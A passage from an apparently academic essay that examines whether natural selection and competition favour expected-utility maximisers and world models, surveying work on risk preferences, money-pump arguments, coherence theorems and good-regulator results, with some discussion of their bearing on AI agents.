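In Rayo and Robson's model, fitness depends on an action *x* and on a state of the world that nobody observes directly. Nature has one piece of evidence about the state, *s*, and the animal has another, *t*. An animal born knowing *s* could simply maximise offspring. If nature could anticipate every possible *t*, it could reward exactly the right action in each case, and the animal would be an automaton. They think neither case describes humans. In the case they consider realistic, *s* shapes the utility function and the animal maximises the expected value of that function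 given *t*.

This can provably work perfectly. Under some assumptions about how actions and states combine, there is a utility function that leads the animal to the same choice as someone who had both pieces of evidence. That function is offspring plus a separate term for each action, and offspring alone would almost never be enough.

Suppose an animal has to decide how much fat to store for winter, and its fitness falls with the square of its distance from the ideal amount. Past winters suggest 10 units, while this year's signs suggest 6. If the evidence from past winters is three times as precise, the best estimate is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. An animal that cared only about offspring, and knew only this year's signs, would store 6. But an animal with the same knowledge whose utility is its number of offspring minus 3(*x* − 10)², where *x* is the amount stored, would store 9 without needing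 to know about past winters.

The multiplier 3 comes from the formula *λ*/(1 − *λ*), where *λ* is nature's share of the total precision, here 0.75. The multiplier is zero if the ancestral evidence is uninformative, and it grows without limit as the animal's own evidence becomes uninformative. Rayo and Robson use this to explain why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though the rivers are more dangerous in total. There is almost never a good reason to approach a polar bear, while the decision to cross a river depends on conditions that the hiker can see but her ancestors couldn't.

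Offspring remain in the utility function in both this model and Samuelson and Swinkels's, except in the extreme case where the animal's own evidence is uninformative. So the two models mostly explain why an animal would want food as well as offspring, while the small-sample argument explains why it might want food instead. Rayo and Robson also accept that other mechanisms could in principle have achieved the same result as tastes, and that the use of tastes may be an accident of evolutionary history. Their model shows that proxy goals can be as good as any alternative, but step 5 needs a stronger result if it is the claim that selection will produce them.

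### Risks that everyone shares

Samuelson and Swinkels, like Rayo and Robson, assume that the animal maximises expected utility. Whether selection would produce such an animal depends on whether members of a lineage take risks separately or together.

Suppose a safe option multiplies an animal's descendants by 1.2 each generation, while a gamble multiplies them by 2.0 or 0.6 with equal probability, which is 1.3 on average. If each animal's luck is independent, about half of a large lineage that gambles does well in every generation and half does badly, so the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.3 each generation, faster than one that takes the safe option.

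Now suppose everyone shares the same luck, because it depends on the weather. The whole lineage doubles in a good generation and shrinks to 60% in a bad one. A good generation and a bad one together multiply it by 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the gamble's long-run growth factor is √1.2, or about 1.10 per generation, which is now lower than the safe option's.

| What members of the lineage do | Growth per generation | Typical descendants per founder after 100 generations |
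|---|---|---|
| All gamble, with separate luck | 1.30 | 250 billion |
| All gamble, with shared luck | 1.10 | 9,100 |
| All take the safe option | 1.20 | 83 million |
| A random quarter gamble, with shared luck | 1.21 | 230 million |

The shared gamble still averages 1.3 per generation over all possible histories, but a few extremely lucky histories account for that average. The gamblers are ahead of the cautious lineage in about 7% of histories after 100 generations, and in roughly one in a million after 1,000.

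Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, proves the general result that selection in a fixed environment favours the type with the most expected offspring. That type maximises expected utility over goods such as food, where the utility of an amount of food is the expected number of offspring it produces. In a random environment, selection instead favours a type that dislikes shared risk more than independent risk, and its choices violate expected-utility theory.

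Such a type may even choose the gamble with worse prospects for each individual. A shared gamble on 2.1 or 0.7 offers an individual better prospects than an independent gamble on 2.0 or 0.6. But the lineage grows by a factor of only 1.21 under the shared gamble, compared with 1.3 under the independent one.

The last row of the table is another violation. If a random quarter of the lineage gambles each time, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.4 in good generations and 1.05 in bad ones, which beats both pure strategies in the long run. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a random mixture of two options to both of them, so no utility function over an individual's own offspring fits the winning behaviour.

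It does fit a utility function over relative numbers of offspring. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Curry in which selection favours individuals that maximise their own offspring relative to the average for everyone else. In the mixed lineage, a gambler has 2.0/1.4 times the average number of offspring in good generations and 0.6/1.05 times the average in bad ones, and the mean of these two ratios is 1. A cautious animal's ratios, 1.2/1.4 and 1.2/1.05, also have a mean of 1, so neither animal gains by switching.

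Economists disagree about how much this matters in nature. Robson and Robalino discuss a model by Robatto and Szentes in which animals reproduce and die continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. A lineage that spends half its time growing at one rate and half at another grows at the average of the two, so shared risk is no worse than independent risk. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* also uses continuous time, but it distinguishes variations in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly cut the population. It represents the variations with an ordinary expected-utility term and the disasters with a separate term.

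The extra disadvantage of shared risk generally returns when birth or death rates depend on age. If all animals breed at a single age, the results are essentially those in the table. Most animals take time to mature, so Robson's version seems more realistic, although the size of the effect will differ between species.

There is some evidence of the predicted attitude in people. Robson and Robalino report an experiment by Oprea and Robalino in which subjects chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. Each box earned money unless a randomly placed laser hit the stack, in which case the subject got nothing. Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when they played alone. They took less risk when the same laser also determined the payoffs of 30 other people, even if their choice had no effect on those people. The extra caution disappeared when the others' payoffs were negatively correlated with theirs.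 Standard theory predicts no difference between these conditions. The effect was small, though, about the size of the difference in risk aversion between men and women, and money in a laboratory is very different from offspring.

### Deriving the axioms from evolution

Others have tried to derive the axioms of rational choice from evolution. Cooper (2009), in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, presents a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies, roughly those that no rival strategy can displace, conform to the postulates of the statistician Leonard Savage. These postulates imply that a chooser acts as if it assigned probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. Cooper's wider thesis, which Miller (2009) calls bold in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, is that evolutionary pressures explain the standards of logic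 as well as our ability to reason.

One of Savage's postulates shows why the derivation is plausible. If two strategies have the same result in wet territories, the choice between them should depend only on dry territories. When risks are independent, selection satisfies this postulate because the wet territories add the same amount to the expected offspring of both strategies, so they can't affect which spreads. Selection also rules out cycles in this case, because if A produces more expected offspring than B, and B more than C, then A produces more than C.

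However, Cooper's *Appendix* (2009) proves the theorem only under the conditions of a particular model, Model 1, and Robson's lineages with shared luck show that other conditions can give a different answer. *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* draws the radical conclusion that evolutionary theory should supply a more generally applicable theory of rationality, to which the theory of rational choice would reduce. On that view, a conflict between selection and Savage's postulates would count against the postulates.

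In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) argues that evolution has more in common with non-expected utility theories than with expected utility theory, to which Cooper and others have linked it. Economists developed non-expected utility theories partly because people systematically violate the axioms of expected utility theory. Many of these theories let a chooser weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. They also distinguish between refusing a gamble out of dislike for risk itself and refusing it because the larger prize is worth little more to the chooser. Okasha retells a story about a professional gambler who is offered either one copy of a book or a coin toss for three copies or none. He takes the single copy because he has no use for the others, and he is indignant when a utility theorist calls him risk-averse.

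The same two reasons apply to evolution. Suppose a forager can have 5 units of food for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of 9 units and 1 unit. The gamble may be worse because extra food brings diminishing returns in offspring, just as extra copies of the book were useless to the gambler. But even when offspring are exactly proportional to food, variation can harm the lineage if its members share the same luck.

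The mixed lineage shows how decision weights could arise. Good and bad generations are equally likely, but an extra descendant is a smaller share of the population in a good generation, when everyone does well. Adjusting for this gives good generations a weight of 43% and bad ones 57%, which makes the gamble worth 0.43 × 2.0 + 0.57 × 0.6 = 1.2, the same as the safe option. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* reaches a similar conclusion with a principal-agent model. Combining proxy goals with pessimistic weights can maximise fitness in a varying environment, which proxy goals alone don't do. This is partly because growth is multiplicative, so a single generation with no survivors wipes out all earlier gains.

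The dispute is partly about how to describe the outcomes. The same lineage violates expected-utility theory if the outcomes are an animal's own offspring, but satisfies it if they are its offspring relative to everyone else's. Okasha's point still matters for step 6, because predicting this animal's behaviour from its own prospects alone would give the wrong answer.

### Choices that only look irrational

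Even without shared risk, selection can favour choices that seem to break the axioms. The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara, with various colleagues, have modelled animals that feed or survive as well as possible but choose in cycles, or change their choice when given an extra option they don't take. This can happen because the best choice depends on the animal's energy reserves, or because the options available now are a sign of what will be available later.

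A hypothetical forager chooses nuts over berries because nuts contain more energy, and berries over leaves for the same reason. But nuts and leaves grow together only on a slope where hawks hunt, and cracking nuts is noisy, so when the forager finds both, it eats the leaves. An observer who records only the foods sees it prefer nuts to berries, berries to leaves, and leaves to nuts.

An added option can have a similar effect. Suppose that a nut takes ten minutes to crack and yields 12 units of energy, while berries yield 1 unit a minute. The forager normally chooses the nut. But if it sees a certain flower, it expects rich fruit to fall nearby within two minutes and rivals to take it soon afterwards. It then picks berries instead, because it can stop at any time to get the fruit. The flower reverses the choice between nut and berries, even though it looks like an irrelevant alternative because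 the forager never eats it.

The usual reply is that these choices are rational once we describe the situation fully. "Nuts where hawks hunt" and "nuts where they don't" are different options, and listing them separately removes the cycle. I think this reply is right about the forager, since hawks and falling fruit affect its survival. But we could explain away any inconsistency if we were free to redescribe the options however we liked, so the reply has content only if we can specify in advance which differences matter and check that the animal's choices change with them.

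### When the surroundings change

Proxy goals rely on regularities in past environments, so they can fail in new ones. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that moths fly towards light because doing so brings them into contact with other moths. A moth circling a street lamp is still following that preference, but may gain nothing from it.

An unwelcome craving can still be adaptive. In their model, someone who can ignore cashews in the pantry but not on the table may have exactly the utility function that selection favours, even in the environment where it evolved. By contrast, the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter is no longer useful to most people who feel it today, because they don't face the risk of famine that made it useful.

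Learning may not solve the problem, as the fat-storing animal shows. Suppose that food is now available all winter, so the ideal store is 4 units, and that the animal correctly infers this from the year's signs. Its utility function still includes the inherited taste for storing 10, so it stores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 units. If its ancestors' evidence had been only a third as precise as its own, it would have inherited a weaker taste and stored 5.5 units. The more reliable a regularity was in the past, the more the inherited taste outweighs evidence that the regularity has ended.

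Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make an animal pursue reproduction either, because it can make the animal better at getting what it wants without changing what it wants. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and fertility fell, as a sign that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods. Contraception lets people have sex without reproducing, and those who use it usually understand how the two are connected. They have learned that selection favoured reproduction in their ancestors, but that doesn't give them a reason to pursue it.

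Selection could eventually correct such tastes, but slowly. An inherited trait with a 10% reproductive advantage would need 73 generations to spread from a frequency of one in 1,000 to one half. At 25 years a generation, that is about 1,800 years, and modern contraception has existed for only a few generations.

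## Whether selection against exploitable choices produces expected-utility maximisers

An animal that wants food and warmth more than offspring may have consistent or inconsistent preferences. Some AI safety researchers have argued that a clever trader can repeatedly take resources from an agent whose preferences conflict, so selection should leave only agents that act like expected-utility maximisers. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro sketched this argument in 2007 and 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. The argument is the main support for step 6.

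### Four axioms

The argument borrows a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. (A certain outcome is a lottery with one prize.) The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
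- Transitivity: an agent that likes nuts at least as much as berries, and berries at least as much as leaves, likes nuts at least as much as leaves.
- Independence: an agent that prefers nuts to berries also prefers a 30% chance of nuts to a 30% chance of berries, if the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: an agent that prefers nuts to berries and berries to leaves will give up certain berries for a gamble between nuts and leaves if the chance of nuts is high enough, and will keep the berries if it is low enough.

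An agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The axioms also provide a way to find the utility function. We can assign nuts a utility of 1 and leaves a utility of 0. The forager will be indifferent between getting berries for sure and a gamble with some chance of nuts, say 70%, and leaves otherwise. Berries then have a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace berries with that gamble in any lottery, so a coin toss between berries and leaves is as good as a 35% chance of nuts. Every lottery over the three foods reduces to a chance of nuts in this way, and the forager prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

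### The money pump

The theorem contains nothing about losses or exploitation, as Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*. Separate arguments, called money pumps, connect the theorem to exploitation.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit each time to get the thing it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and 1 unit, then B for C and 1 unit, then A for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, 3 units poorer. Each repetition of these trades costs it another 3 units.

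An agent that foresees the offers can do better. Suppose the trader offers each swap only once and leaves at the first refusal. The agent can work out that if it swapped C for B, it would then pay to swap B for A. It prefers C to A, so it makes only the first swap. It ends up with C after paying 1 unit, and it prefers that to keeping A.

Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter standard in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The agent has to end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds arguments that meet this standard for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. The closest case involves an agent that refuses to risk an outcome C at any odds. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. Each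 penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a certain loss, though its choices may look foolish.

However, natural selection can act against choices that don't guarantee a loss. Suppose a forager gives up a berry to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and the rest of its life is worth 10,000 berries to its lineage. Avoiding the risk is worth only a hundred-thousandth of a berry. No money pump has exploited this forager, but lineages that make such trades do worse on average, so selection might enforce continuity where money pumps can't. Immunity to money pumps is also a low standard, since even the leaf-eater meets it.

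### From dominated strategies to extinct ones

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump shows that an inconsistent agent could end up following a dominated strategy in some possible situation. For selection to eliminate such agents, that situation must also arise in practice, and the resulting losses must outweigh the disadvantages of being consistent.

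Suppose an animal uses 6 units of energy over its life to stay consistent, each animal deals with 20 others, and an exploiter takes 3 units from each inconsistent animal it meets. If one animal in 100 is an exploiter, an inconsistent animal loses an average of 20 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.6 units to exploiters, much less than the 6 it saves. If one in five is an exploiter, the average loss is 12. The loss equals the saving when one in ten is an exploiter.

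*Agency and Coherence* gives a reason to expect exploiters to become common. It describes hypothetical replicators with random reflexes, some of which turn one situation into another and then back again. In a world without other agents, these replicators lose out only when they happen to enter such a situation. But once coherent agents exist, they can seek out the incoherent ones and exploit them, which increases the pressure towards coherence. The essay adds that most machine learning models train alone, where the pressure is weaker.

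Selection against exploitable choices can leave some exploitable animals around indefinitely, because exploiters need victims. Suppose an exploiter spends the 6 units for consistency and another 4 to find inconsistent animals and work out their preferences. In a population of inconsistent animals, the first exploiter gains 20 × 3 − 10 = 50 units, so exploiters spread. In a population of exploiters, an animal that is consistent but doesn't look for victims saves 4 units. In a population of those animals, an inconsistent animal saves 6 units and nobody exploits it. All three types do equally well when 10% of the population are exploiters, about 7% are inconsistent and the rest are consistent but don't look for victims.

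A commenter on the essay compares an agent that never makes errors and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that errs on 1% of steps but takes 0.99 units per step. The sloppy agent wins more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because it has a 50.5% chance of completing 68 steps without an error. This is the right comparison if the agents race once for a single prize. But if they do one task after another and any error ruins a task, the sloppy agent completes fewer tasks per hour whenever a task has more than one step. If an error only means repeating the step, both agents average the same speed.

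Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, even for very capable AI systems. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Consistency also does little to prevent more common ways of losing out, such as fraud, threats or a rival's better understanding of the stock market. The effort of making an AI consistent could instead go into teaching it about finance.

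Companies also seem to tolerate inconsistency. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have transitive preferences, but a majority vote gives the board the same cyclic preferences as the agent in the money pump. Many boards in highly competitive markets decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the cycles do little harm, or that voting has benefits that make up for the harm.

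Greater intelligence could make consistency harder. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, possibly because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options contain 120 sets of three that could form a cycle, while 100 options contain 161,700.

The amount of computation grows even faster. An agent that keeps track of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states of the world to consider, and one that keeps track of 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that only acts as if it maximised expected utility must also solve this problem somehow. Bales doesn't consider this decisive, because an agent can group states or approximate, but a coarser picture of the world has its own drawbacks.

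An AI that designs its successor may have another reason not to fix an inconsistency in its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it could break the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor might then spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C.

Bales makes the weaker claim that AI systems will face some pressure to approximate agents that can't be exploited. This pressure will be strongest in situations that come up often, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

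### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if selection removed every exploitable agent, we might learn very little about those that remained. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let *h* be the complete history up to some moment and *a* a possible next action. Define *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and any other action would score 0. For example, a robot that constantly twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

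The victim of a money pump is a maximiser in this sense too. Bales describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences look cyclic, but perhaps it prefers bananas to apples at time 1, carrots to bananas at time 2, and apples to carrots at time 3. On this description, it paid three pence in total and got what it preferred at each time.

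This works because the utility function can depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. A utility function that depends only on the state of the world at a single moment, such as the number of berries a forager has, is much more restrictive. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI would have such a function. It would also leave out some things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

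Shah objects to inferring that an agent has goals from its intelligence alone. He imagines an agent that predicts the world very accurately but whose predictions never affect its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but this is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from the axioms. A selection argument can appeal to such facts, as long as it specifies what is being selected for.

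### Selection on resources

The alignment researcher John Wentworth ties coherence to a resource. According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of his ideas, he assumes that selection favours agents that accumulate the most of something measurable, such as money or energy. He also assumes that agents act by making bets, which may use up some of the resource now and return some later, depending on the state of the world. Under these assumptions, the best way to make decisions is equivalent to maximising expected utility with respect to the resource.

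This answers Shah's objection for the agents it covers, because we can no longer pick a utility function to fit the behaviour. The twitching robot gathers no energy, and the agent with the carrot has lost three pence even if it enjoyed the swaps.

Inconsistent choices can waste resources even when no one exploits them. Suppose a forager spends an extra hour in the wood to get 10 more berries, but doesn't spend an extra hour by the river to get 30 more. If it moved that hour from the wood to the river, it would gain 20 berries in the same total time. To avoid all such waste, the forager has to trade time for berries at a consistent rate, and a utility function over time and berries would describe that rate.

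The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. *Understanding Selection Theorems* acknowledges that resources in this sense don't seem to exist at the level of basic physics, and that a better theorem would derive them instead of assuming them. Real agents may also lack the components that the theorem requires. Selection doesn't always favour the agent with the most of a resource on average, as Robson's lineages with shared luck showed. The theorem also describes only the best possible agent, so the costs that Bales lists still determine how close real agents get to it.

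An agent may not need to calculate much to use its resources consistently. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) introduces the idea with a program that computes the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The program can save time by storing its results in a cache. If the cache contains 9 where it should contain 8, we can find the mistake without recomputing the whole sequence, because 3 + 5 is not 9.

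The values an agent puts on its tools can work in the same way. Suppose a forager has a nut, which is worth 10 units of energy, and a stone that cracks it open 80% of the time. The forager can't eat the nut without the stone, so the stone is worth 8. If the forager has stored a value of 5 for the stone, it will trade the stone for berries worth 6 and lose 2 units on average. It can correct the mistake by comparing the stone's stored value with the stored value of what the stone leads to, without working out how the stone will affect the rest of its life. Many such local corrections can bring a whole set of stored values into line with expected utility.

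*Agency and Coherence* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky describes the effect of training in similar terms. His example is an agent that trades five apples for something, trades that for two oranges, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. Training that eliminates such losses makes the parts of the agent locally coherent, and he thinks the whole agent then imperfectly resembles an ideal utility maximiser.

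### Agents that decline to rank everything

The arguments so far have mostly taken completeness for granted, and Thornley thinks this is a mistake. An agent might have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the extra dollar, you have what he calls a preferential gap.

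Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. An agent that starts with the egg and a dollar (A) can swap them for the album (B), and then swap the album for the egg alone (A−). It has no preference against either swap, but if it makes both, it has lost a dollar for nothing. An agent that decides each swap by tossing a coin will make both one time in four.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album. It didn't prefer A− to B, so refusing doesn't go against its preferences. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. He also argues that the policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. An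 agent with gaps in its preferences can't be an expected-utility maximiser, so avoiding exploitation doesn't require maximisation. This also weakens Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms, because they assume completeness.

A commenter on Thornley's essay replied that its title is wrong, since the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence. The dispute is partly about words. Thornley accepts that one of the theorems, the Complete Class Theorem, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The commenter also found completeness reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a highly capable and useful system that lacks complete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb.

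The policy may be harder to defend as a prediction about selection. If an agent loses a dollar because it didn't foresee a trade, Thornley attributes the loss to its lack of knowledge, not its preferences. But an animal that loses food this way is just as hungry whether its knowledge or its preferences were at fault. An animal with gaps in its preferences needs enough memory and foresight to follow the policy, while one that ranks all its options only has to take the best one on offer. Selection might therefore favour a complete ranking, though this depends on how difficult it is to rank everything.

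A gap in an agent's preferences can also be hard to detect from its behaviour. An agent that swaps the egg (A) for the album (B) and then refuses A− acts like one that prefers the album to the egg. If it had kept the egg, its behaviour would have fitted the opposite preference. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes. He explains that he wants to model how AI systems behave, whereas Thornley is asking whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility.

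### Coalitions and contracts

A coalition of subagents can also have incomplete preferences. Wentworth once argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can't be exploited but isn't a utility maximiser itself, because the trades it accepts depend on what it already has. He and David Lorell reconsider that argument in *Why Not Subagents?*.

Suppose a forager has one part that seeks food and another that seeks safety, and either part can veto a change. Half the offers it gets are for 6 more units of food and 1 unit less safety, which the safety part vetoes. The other half are for 6 more units of safety and 1 unit less food, which the food part vetoes. The forager never accepts a change that makes either part worse off, so nobody can drain its resources through a series of trades, but it also gains nothing from these offers.

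If the two parts agreed in advance to accept both offers, each could expect to gain 6/2 − 1/2 = 2.5 units. With this contract, the forager acts as though it were maximising food plus safety, or any weighted sum in which neither counts more than six times as much as the other. Wentworth attributes the general argument to Nate Soares, whose *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents their discussion. Soares holds that subagents will make contracts with each other until the market's preferences are complete, making it a utility maximiser.

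In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley objects that this conclusion depends on the veto. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to refuse every trade that one of its utility functions ranks below what it already has. The forager could accept both offers without deciding how much food a unit of safety is worth in general, so it could gain from the trades while its preferences stay partly incomplete.

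If food and safety both affect how many offspring the forager has, selection favours a particular rate of exchange between them. A coalition whose parts bargained to a different rate would leave fewer offspring than one with the favoured rate, even if neither could be exploited.

Ngo doubts that bargaining should end in a single utility function. In *Coalitional agency*, he treats an agent's goals as self-interested subagents, and supposes that the agent also has a goal of making its other goals more systematic. The goals bargain, and a goal that gained influence early can keep it after others have become more intelligent. He compares this to how his childhood goals still influence him.

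One of his inspirations is the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom. Two parts of an agent might want to spend a free afternoon differently. If both value fairness, they might agree that a coin toss is better than giving the afternoon to either of them. The agent then strictly prefers a mixture to either of its outcomes, like the preference that selection favoured in the mixed lineage, so no weighted sum of the parts' utilities can produce this preference.

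This preference is safe only if the parts stick to the result. If they reopen the question after the coin lands, they will again prefer a new toss to giving one part the afternoon, and a trader could charge them for each one. Ngo recognises that nothing outside the agent enforces such agreements, and that later versions of the agent may face great pressure to break them. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones.

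Ngo also assumes that external incentives affect the bargaining but don't dominate the agent's behaviour. Strong selection for a resource would be a dominant external incentive, so his proposal may describe agents under less selection pressure than those in Wentworth's argument. Ngo's proposal also lacks a mathematical formulation. *Hierarchical Agency* identifies the same gap and calls for a theory in which a group of agents is the same type of mathematical object as its members.

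### Agents as webs of beliefs

Ngo (2026), in *Agents as webs of beliefs*, suggests an alternative to the usual separation between beliefs and utilities. In his model, each belief is usually consistent with related beliefs, but the whole set doesn't have to be. An action is a belief that makes itself true. For example, my belief that I will move my arm causes my nervous system to move it.

A goal is also a kind of belief in this model. Suppose you think you have a 36% chance of winning a race if you train, a 4% chance if you don't, and a 25% chance of training. Your overall chance of winning is then 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 12%. Suppose also that your goal of winning takes the form of a belief that you have a 28% chance. You can make your beliefs consistent again by raising your estimate of the chance that you will train to 75%, and because this belief is self-fulfilling, you become more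 likely to train.

Ngo points out two problems with this version. A utility maximiser would definitely train, while the 75% probability of training here just follows from the starting numbers. And if the goal were a 50% chance of winning, no amount of training would be enough, so you would have to distort your other beliefs. He therefore replaces the fixed belief with a "drive", which pulls the probability of winning upwards while evidence constrains the other beliefs. Little evidence constrains your probability of training, so the drive can pull it almost to 1. A fully rational agent is the limiting case in which the drives are extremely weak compared with the evidence.

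The model offers an explanation for procrastination, which is puzzling if people do whatever they think is best. Someone may believe that training is a good idea but also expect, from long habit, to stay on the sofa. Ngo leaves several problems open, including whether a web of beliefs could get stuck in a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. He doesn't argue that selection favours webs of beliefs, but if they describe real agents, a maximiser is an extreme case that selection might approach without reaching.

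### The same trades from different mechanisms

The arguments about exploitation support the claim that selection pushes agents that compete for a measurable resource to use it consistently in the situations that matter most, to the extent that the benefits of consistency outweigh its drawbacks. These arguments imply much less about how the agents work internally. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists as an open question whether agents that behave this way must have a particular internal structure.

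Suppose four foragers all refuse to sell a nut-cracking stone for less than 8 units. The first calculates its expected utility, the second looks up a stored value, the third has parts that agreed on the price, and the fourth inherited the price as a fixed rule. Then a drought doubles the value of a nut, so the stone is now worth 16. The first forager raises its price as soon as it learns the new value of nuts. The second does so once it has updated its stored values, and the third has to renegotiate. The fourth keeps selling stones for 8. None of them was exploitable before the drought, so selection against exploitation would not have favoured one over another, except for differences in the resources each needed to run.

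## Theorems that broad competence requires a model of the environment

The four foragers' ways of valuing a stone gave the same result until the drought changed conditions. An agent that has to succeed in many conditions, or at many tasks, may therefore need information that an agent with one familiar task doesn't. Since 1970, researchers have been trying to prove that this information amounts to a model of the environment. If they are right, selection for broad competence also selects for a world model, though not necessarily for a utility function.

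### Regulators and information

The cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. They measured steadiness by entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome. An outcome that never varies has zero entropy, and one that is equally likely to take any of four values has 2 bits.

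Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model, but the mapping can assign the same action to every state.

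Suppose an animal lives in a burrow, and the weather outside is either hot or cold. If the animal plugs the entrance, the burrow stays at 15 degrees whatever the weather. An animal that always plugs the entrance is a perfect regulator, because the burrow's temperature has zero entropy. Its "model" of the weather assigns the same action, plugging the entrance, to both hot and cold weather.

A later theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd separates what an agent can achieve blindly from what it can achieve only with information. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), a guide to this theorem, connects it to the question of whether something that brings about a particular outcome must be modelling its environment. The theorem's usual form is

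Δ*H*(with observation) ≤ Δ*H*(without observation) + *I*

The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy an agent achieves when it can observe the starting state. The first term on the right is the largest reduction any fixed action could achieve from any starting distribution. *I* is the mutual information between the starting state and the agent's action, the number of bits the action reveals about the state.

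Suppose an egg is equally likely to point north, east, south or west, and a bird can give it zero, one, two or three quarter turns. If the bird always makes the same turn, the four directions stay equally likely, so acting blindly removes no uncertainty. A bird that sees where the egg points can always leave it pointing north. This removes 2 bits of uncertainty, and you can learn 2 bits about where the egg first pointed from the bird's choice of turn. If the bird can tell only whether the egg lies along the north–south line, it gets 1 bit and can remove at most 1. The animal in the burrow needs no information because plugging the entrance removes all the uncertainty.

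The bound rules out the constant policy whenever acting without observing the environment isn't enough. But it requires only information about the present state, which a reflex can supply. A bird that inherits a quarter turn for each direction meets the bound exactly, without predicting what any turn will do.

### Adapting to changed environments

Proving a stronger conclusion requires a harder task. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that keep performing well after distributional shifts, which are changes in the probabilities that govern the environment.

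For example, suppose birds and ripe fruit tend to occur in the same trees, either because the fruit attracts the birds or because the birds' droppings ripen the fruit. As long as nothing changes, a forager that follows the birds does well in either case. Then somebody scatters seed under trees without ripe fruit, and the birds move there. The forager should stop following the birds if the fruit had attracted them, but should follow them and wait if their droppings ripen the fruit. If the forager responds correctly to this change and others like it, someone who knew only its responses could work out whether the fruit attracts the birds or the birds ripen the fruit.

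Richens and Everitt prove that any agent whose regret stays below some bound across a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's policies under the different shifts.

The result depends on the set of shifts being large. If scattered seed is the only thing that changes, the forager needs just one extra rule, "ignore birds that are eating seed", and selection could produce that rule without giving the forager a causal model.

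### Pursuing many goals in one environment

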